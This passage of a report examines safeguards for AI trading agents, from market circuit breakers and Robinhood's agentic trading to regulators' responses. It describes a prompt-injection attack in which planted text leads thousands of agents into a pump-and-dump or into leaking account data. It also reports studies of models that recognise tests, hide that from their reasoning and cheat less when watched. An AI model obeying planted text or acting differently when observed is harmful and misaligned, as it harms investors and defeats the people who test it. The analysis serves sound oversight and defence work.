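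The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The table uses figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Change over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Prices rose, then fell back | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Prices recovered a little, then fell again | −9.5% |
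| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Prices resumed lower, recovered, then fell near the close | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Prices fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from six large financial firms, so they were judging their own system. They also could not observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts. Each halt gave investors 15 minutes to absorb the news about the pandemic, but on three of the four days the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

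The 16 March halt began one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had traded in the opening auction. The group considered preventing such early halts but decided against it. CME Group now reopens share index futures five minutes before the shares reopen, to give investors a reference price. An earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and industry representatives had advised this.

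### Evidence that halts harm

Single-share pauses caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when prices dropped sharply at the opening. The exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses in more than 470 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Professional traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the basket is worth $50 and the fund trades at $48, they buy the fund and sell the shares in the basket. When some of those shares have stopped trading, they cannot reliably value the basket or sell all of it, so they may offer only $40 for the fund. An investor whose stop-loss order triggers then sells for $10 less than the fund is worth. The price bands still prevented trades at a penny, but pausing shares separately disrupted the trading that normally keeps related prices in line. A market-wide halt avoids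 this problem because all the shares and funds stop trading at the same time.

Market-wide halts can do harm if they start too easily. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both triggers on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rules. Because the triggers were so close together, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, which made the second more likely. The American working group rejected a 5% trigger because of the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

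### Do language models follow the crowd?

Trading halts limit how far any group of algorithms can push prices. Researchers have begun to test whether traders built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are more or less likely than people to move together.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to have either a high or a low value. Each receives a private signal about which is more likely and can see how others have traded. A participant whose signal suggests a low value, but who buys because the last five people bought, is herding in the sense used in this experiment.

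Hansen and Lee gave four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, the same instructions as the professionals. Depending on the version of the game, the models based 61–97% of their decisions on their private signals, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models set aside their own signals because of others' trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. In those decisions, the models traded against the trend.

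The models relied too heavily on their own signals. If five well-informed people have bought, their purchases are evidence that a trader seeking profit should take into account. Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit, as a financial firm probably would. The models then followed others when doing so was profitable, though still reluctantly. A firm's instructions could therefore cause some of the herding that the basic experiment did not find.

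In another variation, the researchers changed the colours of the signals. The models did about as well as with neutral colours when green meant that a high value was likely and red a low one, but they made very few sound decisions when the meanings were reversed. All of them had presumably learned from human writing that red is a bad sign. Traders who share such an association can all make the same mistake without copying one another, and a test for herding would not detect it.

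The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and firms now have much stronger ones.

### Agreement without copying

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models react to the same information in the same way. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap, because orders that respond to it push the price towards the true value. They then compared the parts of the models' decisions that the gap did not explain.

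If these unexplained parts are independent, they largely cancel out in a large group, as one trader's whim to buy offsets another's to sell. If they are correlated, some of the effect remains however many traders there are:

variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² measures how much the unexplained part of one trader's decisions varies, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010. For a group of 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

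The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether capability was measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings of chatbots. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds in real markets, a regulator could not remove the risk by requiring firms to buy models from different suppliers.

The evidence comes from 21 pairs of seven models, although the paper's appendix lists eight. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would. The unexplained part of a decision may also include sensible reactions to the analysts' opinions, so some of the agreement may not be error.

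Ross and colleagues simulated a market to see how agreement affects prices. It had one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. They mixed language-model traders with others that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market rose. With only language models trading, the price differed from the true value by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

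The effect reversed when every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price error reached five to seven times that in a market of random traders. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 42% of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

These conditions were severe because the comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower value. In a real market, some investors would have other sources and could profit by buying. Ross and colleagues showed that stronger models agree more and that agreement on false information does damage. But their simulations did not isolate the effect of capability on prices, so they did not show directly that a market of stronger models performs worse than one of weaker models.

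Their results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's. A language model may ignore other traders' actions and still sell at the same time as them, because they all read the same report and interpreted it the same way.

### When language models disagree

In another experiment, identical language models failed to act together. For *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors in a fund choose between withdrawing their money early and staying. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on the investors who stay. If the fund's investments are neither strong nor weak, it makes sense for each investor to do what most of the others do.

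Some of the investors used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments. They settled on the same rule and acted together. When the fund's investments carried a risk of default, they withdrew too often, even from strong funds. After a few bad results they stopped choosing to stay, so they never learned that staying was usually better.

The language models reasoned about average returns and avoided this mistake. But in the middling funds they made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left while others stayed. Their choices became more consistent when each model received slightly different private information about the fund, because this helped them make similar predictions about one another.

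A supervisor therefore cannot classify a model as prone to herding once and for all, because the same model might ignore a price trend, agree with its rivals about a news story and misjudge what they will do in a run on a fund. Testing one trader at a time would miss at least the last two behaviours.

### How well halts work on simulated AI traders

Wang and Saxena tested whether the current price bands would contain a group of language-model traders. They asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, how each would trade a holding of 300 shares after various price changes and headlines. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the models' answers, each making a decision every four minutes.

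One simulation began with a large sale modelled on the 2010 flash crash. The price fell by 9.2% without AI agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model, because those agents sold as the price dropped. The fall was 10.8% with Google's model. OpenAI's model did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents made no difference. Price bands like those on American exchanges reduced the fall with DeepSeek's agents to 12.9%.

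The bands did much worse against a false headline. With 400 agents, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in every run, whichever model the agents used. But in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents and the bands switched on, trading never paused, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average used to set the bands fell along with the price.

Suppose a share has been trading at $100 and then loses $2 a minute. After four minutes its price is $92. Its average over the previous five minutes is $96.80, so the lower edge of the band is $91.96, just below the price. A band fixed around the original $100 would have blocked trades below $95, a level the share passed after two and a half minutes.

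Two controls outside the models worked better. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, and the other stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together they limited the fall to 9.2% in the 2010-style crash and to about 1% after the false headline. Neither control requires knowing how a model reasons. A firm or broker could apply them, so checks at single firms can help against a collective failure if they respond to the market price as well as to the firm's own orders.

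The size of a crash can depend heavily on what happens at the limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% trading stop with a stop-loss order that sold the shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. A risk manager might approve such an order as prudent protection for one customer, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of customers have one.

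The simulated market was thin enough that selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. It would take more agents to crash a deeper market. The agents also all had the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. The freeze also halted agents based on Google's model an average of 2.4 times an hour even in calm markets.

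### Project Logos and a halt for faulty AI models

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building its own simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with managers built on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026.

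Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the purpose of this work in a speech that month, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could worsen price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. In her view, regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

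Breeden suggested using simulations to explore several remedies. Developers might build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Authorities might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

A halt of this kind could stop all trading or only the orders that depend on a faulty model. Exchanges can already stop all trading. To stop only the affected orders, they would need to know which orders depend on the model. European algorithm IDs do not show this, because each firm assigns its own.

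A selective halt could also remove buyers when they are most needed. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, language models with accurate information moved prices towards the true value, and agents based on Google's model sometimes bought after a fall. Authorities would have to decide within minutes whether a model was spreading an error or correcting one, which is much harder than checking whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%.

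### Stopping a fall without knowing its cause

The fund's algorithm kept selling after the five-second pause in 2010. It sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery, and the market absorbed them because buyers had returned. A halt can therefore work even while the original cause continues, if willing buyers only need time to act.

A halt is less useful if nothing changes during it. During the pauses in Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents' orders waited in a queue and went ahead when trading resumed. If a false report has caused the sales, 15 minutes may be long enough for the company to deny it and for firms to switch off their agents or give them the correction. If nobody does, the agents will restart with the same instructions and the same false report.

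A halt also does not make anyone answerable for the fall. Staff at two agencies took almost five months to publish an explanation of the 2010 crash, and the exchange's owner disputed part of it a day later. Better records would make such an investigation faster, but investigators might still find that fifty firms had each made a reasonable sale. Other traders would still have lost money, but regulators might have nobody to charge under rules written for single firms.

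## AI agents in retail brokerage accounts: Robinhood in 2026

On 27 May 2026 the American online broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. An AI agent uses a general-purpose AI model to plan and take actions with little human direction. Customers can let an outside product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, buy and sell shares with their money. The customer, the broker and the AI company all play a part in each trade, but the broker may be the only one with a securities licence.

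### What the agent can do

Robinhood's launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026) describes a trial version of "Agentic Trading", limited to shares. The agent connects to Robinhood's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside software. In June, Robinhood's support page *Trading with your agent* listed the tools available through the server. They let the agent look up prices and holdings, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel an order. The agent could not sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall in price, and none of the listed tools moved money out of Robinhood.

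The customer opens a separate account for the agent and puts money into it. The agent can trade only in that account, so a customer who deposits $2,000 and does not borrow can lose at most $2,000 on shares. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the account numbers, balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade and shows the agent's activity in its app, where the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. At launch, Robinhood said agents would preview orders "when appropriate". A customer could also let an agent trade without asking for confirmation.

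### Changes since the launch

By the time Robinhood published its second-quarter 2026 results, agents could also trade options and cryptocurrencies. Options make mistakes more costly, because an option can lose its entire value within days. Robinhood reported that nearly 100,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, though some of those accounts may be inactive.

Robinhood has since added agents that customers can set up in its app. The customer picks a model, and the agent comes ready to scan the market, review the portfolio and trade. Robinhood says on its product page that trade approvals are on by default and that agents will soon be able to trade continuously or on a schedule. The comparison site Finder describes the approval default as a feature of the in-app agents, so the default may not cover outside agents.

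An approval setting is most reliable if Robinhood's server holds each order until the customer confirms it. If the agent is only supposed to ask first, a fault in the agent could make it place the order without asking.

### From an instruction to an order

Suppose a customer has $10,000 in an account that an outside agent can trade for her. She holds $6,000 in a chipmaker (120 shares at $50 each) and $4,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market. She wants to return to an equal split if trouble comes, so she tells the agent to "rebalance when the news turns bad" and to act without asking her.

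1. The customer types the instruction on the AI company's platform. Robinhood's terms treat every investment decision in the account as hers. Securities law forbids her to commit fraud or manipulation but does not require her to test the agent.
2. The agent finds a report of a fire at the chipmaker's factory and decides that this is bad news. The AI company owes her an adviser's duty of care over that judgment only if the law treats it as an investment adviser.
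3. The agent asks Robinhood for her holdings and current prices. Robinhood must protect her personal information in its own systems. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply.
4. The agent works out that it should sell 20 chipmaker shares for $1,000 and put the money into the fund. Under an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must reasonably believe that the trade is in the customer's best interest. Robinhood classes the account as self-directed, which means that the customer makes the decisions, so the rule would not normally apply.
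5. The agent sends the order to Robinhood, which must keep a record of it and supervise its own business. The broker that sends the order on to an exchange must apply the checks in the market access rule. An order to sell $1,000 of a large company's shares passes them easily.
6. Robinhood, or a trading firm it uses, carries out the sale. Robinhood must take reasonable care to get the customer a good price, a duty known as best execution. If the order goes to an exchange, the exchange matches it like any other.
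7. Robinhood notifies the customer. Its terms make her responsible for checking that the agent is working as she intended.

Robinhood has several duties regarding an order that an AI agent places, but nobody clearly has a duty to check the agent's reasons for it. No exchange tests the agent, and Robinhood says it does not audit the agent either. In India, by contrast, an exchange would have to register an algorithm that a company supplied to retail customers.

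The agent can trade in only one account, so the account roughly identifies which orders are the agent's. It does not show which AI model chose them.

### Misread instructions and unsuitable trades

The agent might take "rebalance" to mean selling all 120 of the customer's shares in the chipmaker. Suppose the report of the fire is false and the price rises to $55 the next day. She would miss $600 in gains, instead of the $100 she would have missed by selling 20 shares. A $6,000 order is as ordinary as a $1,000 order, so a limit on order size would catch the mistake only if it were so low that it also blocked some of her normal trades.

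Requiring the customer to approve each trade would help, since she would probably notice that the agent was trying to sell everything. It would help less with the false report, because she might believe it too. If she is asleep when the news breaks, the agent has to wait for her, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the trade. A customer who receives dozens of requests a week may also start approving them without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with his warnings.

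An agent can also carry out an instruction correctly and still make an unsuitable trade. Suppose another customer has $10,000 that he needs for rent over the next few months. He asks his agent to find a promising investment, and it puts the whole amount into one small drug company. The order is within his means and priced fairly. A human adviser would have had to ask when he needed the money.

Self-directed customers could always make this mistake themselves, and brokers did not have to stop them. But a customer who uses an agent may reasonably think it has taken his circumstances into account. Before a customer's first options trade, American brokers must at least collect information about him and approve the account. That approval covers his use of options in general, not the suitability of a particular trade or of the agent.

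### Planted text

An agent that reads the news also reads text written by strangers. A language model receives both the customer's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and does not always distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore hide a sentence in a page instructing any agent that reads it to do something else, a technique called prompt injection.

None of the tools in Robinhood's June list moved money out of an account, so an attacker could not have told an agent to send him the customer's savings. He could still profit through the market. Suppose he owns shares in a tiny company with normal trading of $400,000 a day, and he plants text that leads 2,000 agents to buy $500 of the shares each. Their $1 million of purchases equals two and a half days of normal trading, and he sells to them as the price rises.

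Each $500 order would pass the broker's limits. If all the customers use one broker, its surveillance could detect thousands of accounts suddenly buying an obscure share, although the broker might not know why. If they use ten brokers, each would see a smaller burst of orders. Indian exchanges issue IDs that let them group orders from the same commercial program, but American exchanges do not.

*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that criminals increasingly use stolen logins of brokers' staff to push up the prices of small companies' shares. One such login gives access to every account the employee handles. Planted text could have the same effect without a stolen password.

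The attacker could also try to steal information. An agent that can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts might follow a hidden instruction to copy their contents to another website, if its other tools allow that. The separate trading account limits how much money the agent can lose, but it does not prevent such a leak. Robinhood could reduce this risk by letting agents read only the account in which they trade, though they could then no longer consider the customer's other investments.

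### A new model behind the same agent

Suppose the customer with the chipmaker shares watches her agent for a month. It ignores rumours and makes only small sales, so she stops checking it. The AI company then replaces the model with a newer version, which treats rumours as bad news and makes larger sales. She has not changed her instruction, and Robinhood has not changed its software, so both may be unaware that the agent's behaviour has changed since she tested it.

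Robinhood has more control over its in-app agents, but it still depends on a supplier for the model. Its employees tested an early version with real money under the company's *AI Agent Agreement*. The customer terms may differ. Anthropic operated the model, and Robinhood provided the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. Robinhood promised to tell testers if it switched suppliers, but said that the available models and safety controls could change without notice.

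The agent also kept a memory of the tester's account and earlier conversations, which influenced what it did next. Two customers with the same model and instruction could therefore get different trades, and an agent's behaviour could change without any update. A broker testing such an agent would have to choose which memories to test it with.

### Stopping and reconstructing

A customer can disconnect an agent that misbehaves. Under the employee terms, disconnecting an agent blocked new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. If customers' agents work the same way, someone who disconnects an agent with 30 unfilled orders must cancel those orders separately. European trading firms, by contrast, must have a kill function that cancels unfilled orders.

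The employee version also let users schedule tasks, called automations, that could run as often as once a minute and place several trades each time. With approvals off, a task that placed two trades a minute could make 780 in a regular U.S. trading day of six and a half hours. The customer would get notifications, but she would need to be looking at her phone to stop the task early.

An investigator trying to find out what went wrong would need the customer's instruction, the text the agent read, the version of the model and the requests the agent sent to Robinhood. Robinhood said in its launch announcement that its support staff could review exactly what a customer had asked an agent to do and what the agent had done. That is easier for an in-app agent. The employee terms let the company log the tester's instructions and the agent's answers and actions.

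When a customer uses an outside AI agent, their conversation takes place on the AI company's platform, and Robinhood may see only the requests that reach its server. The SEC can routinely inspect Robinhood's records, but if the AI company is unregistered, the SEC would normally have to ask the customer for the conversation or issue a subpoena. By then, any news page the agent read may have changed.

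### What Robinhood's terms can and cannot do

Robinhood tells customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". It also says that customers assume all risk for the agents' orders and that Robinhood is not responsible for losses from the agents' decisions.

There is a reasonable case for not making a broker pay for every bad trade by a customer's AI agent. Self-directed customers have long made their own decisions, sometimes with software the broker never saw. A broker cannot test every AI system a customer might connect, especially if the systems change every few weeks. If it had to pay for all their bad trades, it would probably refuse to connect agents at all. Some customers would then give their passwords to agents that operate the broker's website as a person would. Those agents would have access to all the customers' money, rather than only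 the money in a separate account.

Robinhood is much better placed than its customers to prevent harm. It designed the connection, decides which tools agents receive and can compare the behaviour of thousands of agents. A customer who has never tested software can do little with a warning that it may behave unexpectedly. Robinhood also advertised the product as a way to manage investments "safely and autonomously".

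The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also limits these terms, because it voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it or FINRA's rules. Robinhood can have a customer agree to bear an ordinary trading loss, but the agreement cannot release the broker from its duties to supervise its business, keep records and seek good prices. A customer might therefore be unable to recover her $600 even though regulators could punish the broker for poor controls.

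The disclaimer may protect Robinhood less when the agent is inside its own app. If such an agent reads a customer's holdings and suggests selling 20 shares, the SEC could ask whether Robinhood has made a recommendation. The answer depends partly on whether a customer could reasonably see the message as a call to act and how closely it fits her circumstances. In its employee terms, Robinhood describes the agent as its own product built on another company's model, and states that the agent's output is not a recommendation. That statement would not settle the question, and if the SEC decided the output was a recommendation, Regulation Best Interest would apply.

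Robinhood's employee terms also made the tester fully responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, intended or not. Such a contract can settle whether Robinhood or the tester pays, but a prosecutor may still have to prove intent. An agent that learned to place decoy orders would therefore raise the same problem as the learning algorithms discussed earlier.

### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, four weeks after the launch, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins with 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Representative Foster, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply.

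The members asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, a question central to Robinhood's position. They also asked whether the SEC had approved any such product or required safeguards, such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals and logs. Other questions covered planted text, false or outdated information, and the danger that similar agents would trade alike.

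The members urged the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal that it had withdrawn in June 2025. The proposal addressed conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. It would fit Robinhood's in-app agents better than an agent the customer brings, because an outside AI company may have no financial interest in how often the customer trades.

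The letter also asked when an AI company would have to register. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is generally someone in the business of advising others on securities for pay. An AI company could reply that it sells a general tool that most people use for other things, and that customers decide to use it for trading. The Act excludes publishers of general financial publications, an exclusion the Supreme Court has linked to impersonal advice.

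This reply is more convincing for a chatbot that explains what a share is than for an agent that studies one person's portfolio and trades it, because the agent tailors its decisions to the customer and she may pay a monthly fee for it. If the company counted as an adviser, it would owe her duties of care and loyalty, and it would need to know, for example, when she needed the money. Whether charging for a general-purpose subscription makes a company an adviser remains unsettled.

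Registration would also leave some agents without a responsible developer. Robinhood accepts any platform that supports MCP connections, so a customer could use a model downloaded and run on her own computer. The organisation that trained the model could not switch it off and might not know that she was trading with it. The broker would then be the only licensed firm involved.

### Whose agents FINRA has in mind

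FINRA has published advice on AI agents in two annual reports. *GenAI*, a chapter of the December 2025 report, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or reason in so many steps that their actions are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, when to involve a person, and how to restrict what agents do.

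This advice was for firms "exploring and developing AI agents". It came five months before Robinhood's launch and did not discuss customers who bring their own agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a blog post by senior FINRA official Greg Ruppert, kept to the same subject. It described the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore for their own use, including agents that devise strategies and execute trades. The post created no new requirements.

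According to Almazora, FINRA suggested in its December 2026 report that agents have narrow access to systems and no access to those used for trading, payments or account changes. It also suggested detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut agents down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

The advice on access probably concerns agents that a firm uses in its own work. Taken literally, it would rule out Robinhood's product, whose purpose is to let an agent trade. The suggestions are examples of how a firm can control its systems, and Almazora does not describe them as applying to customers' agents. If FINRA had wanted brokers to stop offering a product that tens of thousands of people had signed up for, it would presumably have said so directly.

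There is some logic in treating a broker's own agents differently from those its customers connect. A faulty agent inside the broker's systems might reach every customer's account, whereas a customer's agent can trade in only one. But FINRA's warning about agents that act with little human checking applied "regardless of their specific use case", and such agents are equally hard to audit whoever connects them. FINRA would also need to say which group in-app agents belong to, since the broker supplies them but the customer gives the instructions.

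Even if the advice does not cover customers' agents, FINRA's ordinary rules still apply to the broker. FINRA's supervision rule requires a system reasonably designed for the firm's business, which at Robinhood now includes accounts that agents trade. An examiner could ask how the firm would detect 2,000 agents buying stock in the same tiny company, without asking how any of the agents works.

### The FCA's expectations

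The FCA addressed customers' agents more directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should prepare for customers who deal with them through agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

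Robinhood's design would meet some of these expectations. The agent has its own connection and account, so the broker knows when it is dealing with an agent, and the customer has to authorise it. It is harder to establish what the customer has consented to. She agreed that the agent could trade, but if it places an order to sell 120 shares when she wanted to sell 20, the broker cannot detect the mistake from the order.

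The FCA also said that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance when they use an AI system, whether they built or bought it. This would cover an agent that a British broker offered in its own app. If a customer connected their own agent, the broker's responsibility would depend more on how it handled the connection, because the agent would not be the broker's system.

AI companies also received a warning that they may need the FCA's authorisation even if they describe themselves as technology providers, Albu reports. This depends on what their agents do, and activities that may require authorisation include giving financial advice. The FCA intends to keep assessing these products as they change, so an update that turned an information service into an adviser could bring the company under regulation, though the FCA would still have to learn of the update.

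British firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A broker under that duty would find it harder to rely on a disclaimer like Robinhood's, because warning that agents may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information would show that it had foreseen those errors. The broker could still argue that the customer's own agent caused the loss, and the FCA's expectations, as Albu describes them, do not specify who would then have to pay.

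## Whether the same methods work for AI agents outside markets

Securities regulators can govern programs they do not understand partly because of how markets are set up. Orders reach an exchange only through its members, and a licensed firm with capital is responsible for each one. Every order has the same few fields, such as price and quantity, and most of the harm it can do is financial. Venues record each order, and exchanges can stop trading. AI agents outside markets often lack these conditions.

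### One agent and six conditions

Suppose someone who runs a small online shop uses an AI agent to maintain the website, answer customers' emails and buy inventory from suppliers.

| Condition | Writing software | Sending email | Buying stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory gateway | None, since code can run on any computer | None, since anyone can run a mail server | Usually a bank or card network |
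| Licensed firm with capital | None | None | The bank |
| Standard format | For the code's grammar, but not for its effects | For addresses, but not for the message | Amount, payee and time |
| Harm measurable in money | Sometimes | Seldom | Mostly |
| Complete records | Only if the owner keeps old versions | Split between mail providers | Payments, but not the agent's reasons |
| Someone able to halt it | The web host, unless the code also runs elsewhere | The mail provider, for future emails | The bank, before it pays |

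Of the tasks a shop might give an AI agent, ordering inventory is the most like trading. If the agent orders 5,000 mugs instead of 50, the bank has a record of the payment and the shop can calculate its loss. But if the agent emails a customer's address to someone she is hiding from, the email looks like any other, and money cannot undo the harm. If the agent writes faulty code, the fault may cause no harm for months, until a thief uses it to copy customers' card details.

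Governments can sometimes halt an AI model, but one recent halt had no published triggers like those that stock exchanges use. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, the company switched both off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. The company understood the concern to be what it considered a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards.

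Access returned about three weeks later. Anthropic had a commercial interest in criticising the order, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. American traders, by comparison, know in advance how far the S&P 500 must fall before trading halts. Halting a general-purpose model also stops its harmless uses, so a shop that relied on a Fable 5 agent to maintain its website would have lost that service because of a cybersecurity problem.

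### What replaces the size of an order

A spending cap works for purchases much as it does for orders. The shop's owner could give the agent a card with a limit of $500 a day. She could also limit how many emails it sends an hour and how many lines of code it changes a day. Those limits would stop a program stuck in a loop, like the faulty router at Citigroup.

Limiting order size is useful in a market because doubling a position roughly doubles the possible loss. But the harm from an email or a code change has little to do with its size. One email can contain the details of all 8,000 of a company's customers, and deleting one line of code can switch off the password check.

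Limiting what the agent can access would do more to reduce harm. If it can open only the record of the customer it is answering, one email can leak only one customer's details. Robinhood's separate account for agents limits financial losses in the same way.

The owner can also sort actions by whether she can undo them. The agent might freely change a test copy of the website but need her approval to change the live one. Emails to more than ten people might wait an hour before going out. A hard block would prevent actions nobody can reverse, such as erasing the backups.

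Like a price collar, these limits work without any knowledge of the model, but they are harder to set. A collar can use the market price as its reference, and there is no equivalent for judging whether an email is normal. Setting the limits also requires knowing how the owner's systems fit together, because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, such as reading private records and sending email. A shop owner is unlikely to notice every such combination, so the company that supplies the agent would have to set sensible defaults.

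### Models that recognise tests

A conventional trading algorithm normally handles a test message the same way as a live one. But many AI models can distinguish a test from real use, so a good test result may not predict how an agent will behave once deployed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was practical or to measure performance. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. On an earlier benchmark (Needham and colleagues, 2025),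 models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks performed by agents.

These experiments measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble an AI company's traffic.

To check whether a model knows it is being tested, developers often read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases. A supervisor who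 read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

Reading the model's internal state does not yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of this out of its reasoning. They tried three kinds of interpretability tool, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal that separated tests from real conversations in all six models examined. But that signal barely matched what the models wrote, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no indication that the model had recognised a test.

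The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

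Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers using interpretability tools judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

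OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what most people fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's aim did, and the correct aim and a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that infers the wrong aim may therefore fail a test and still behave well at work.

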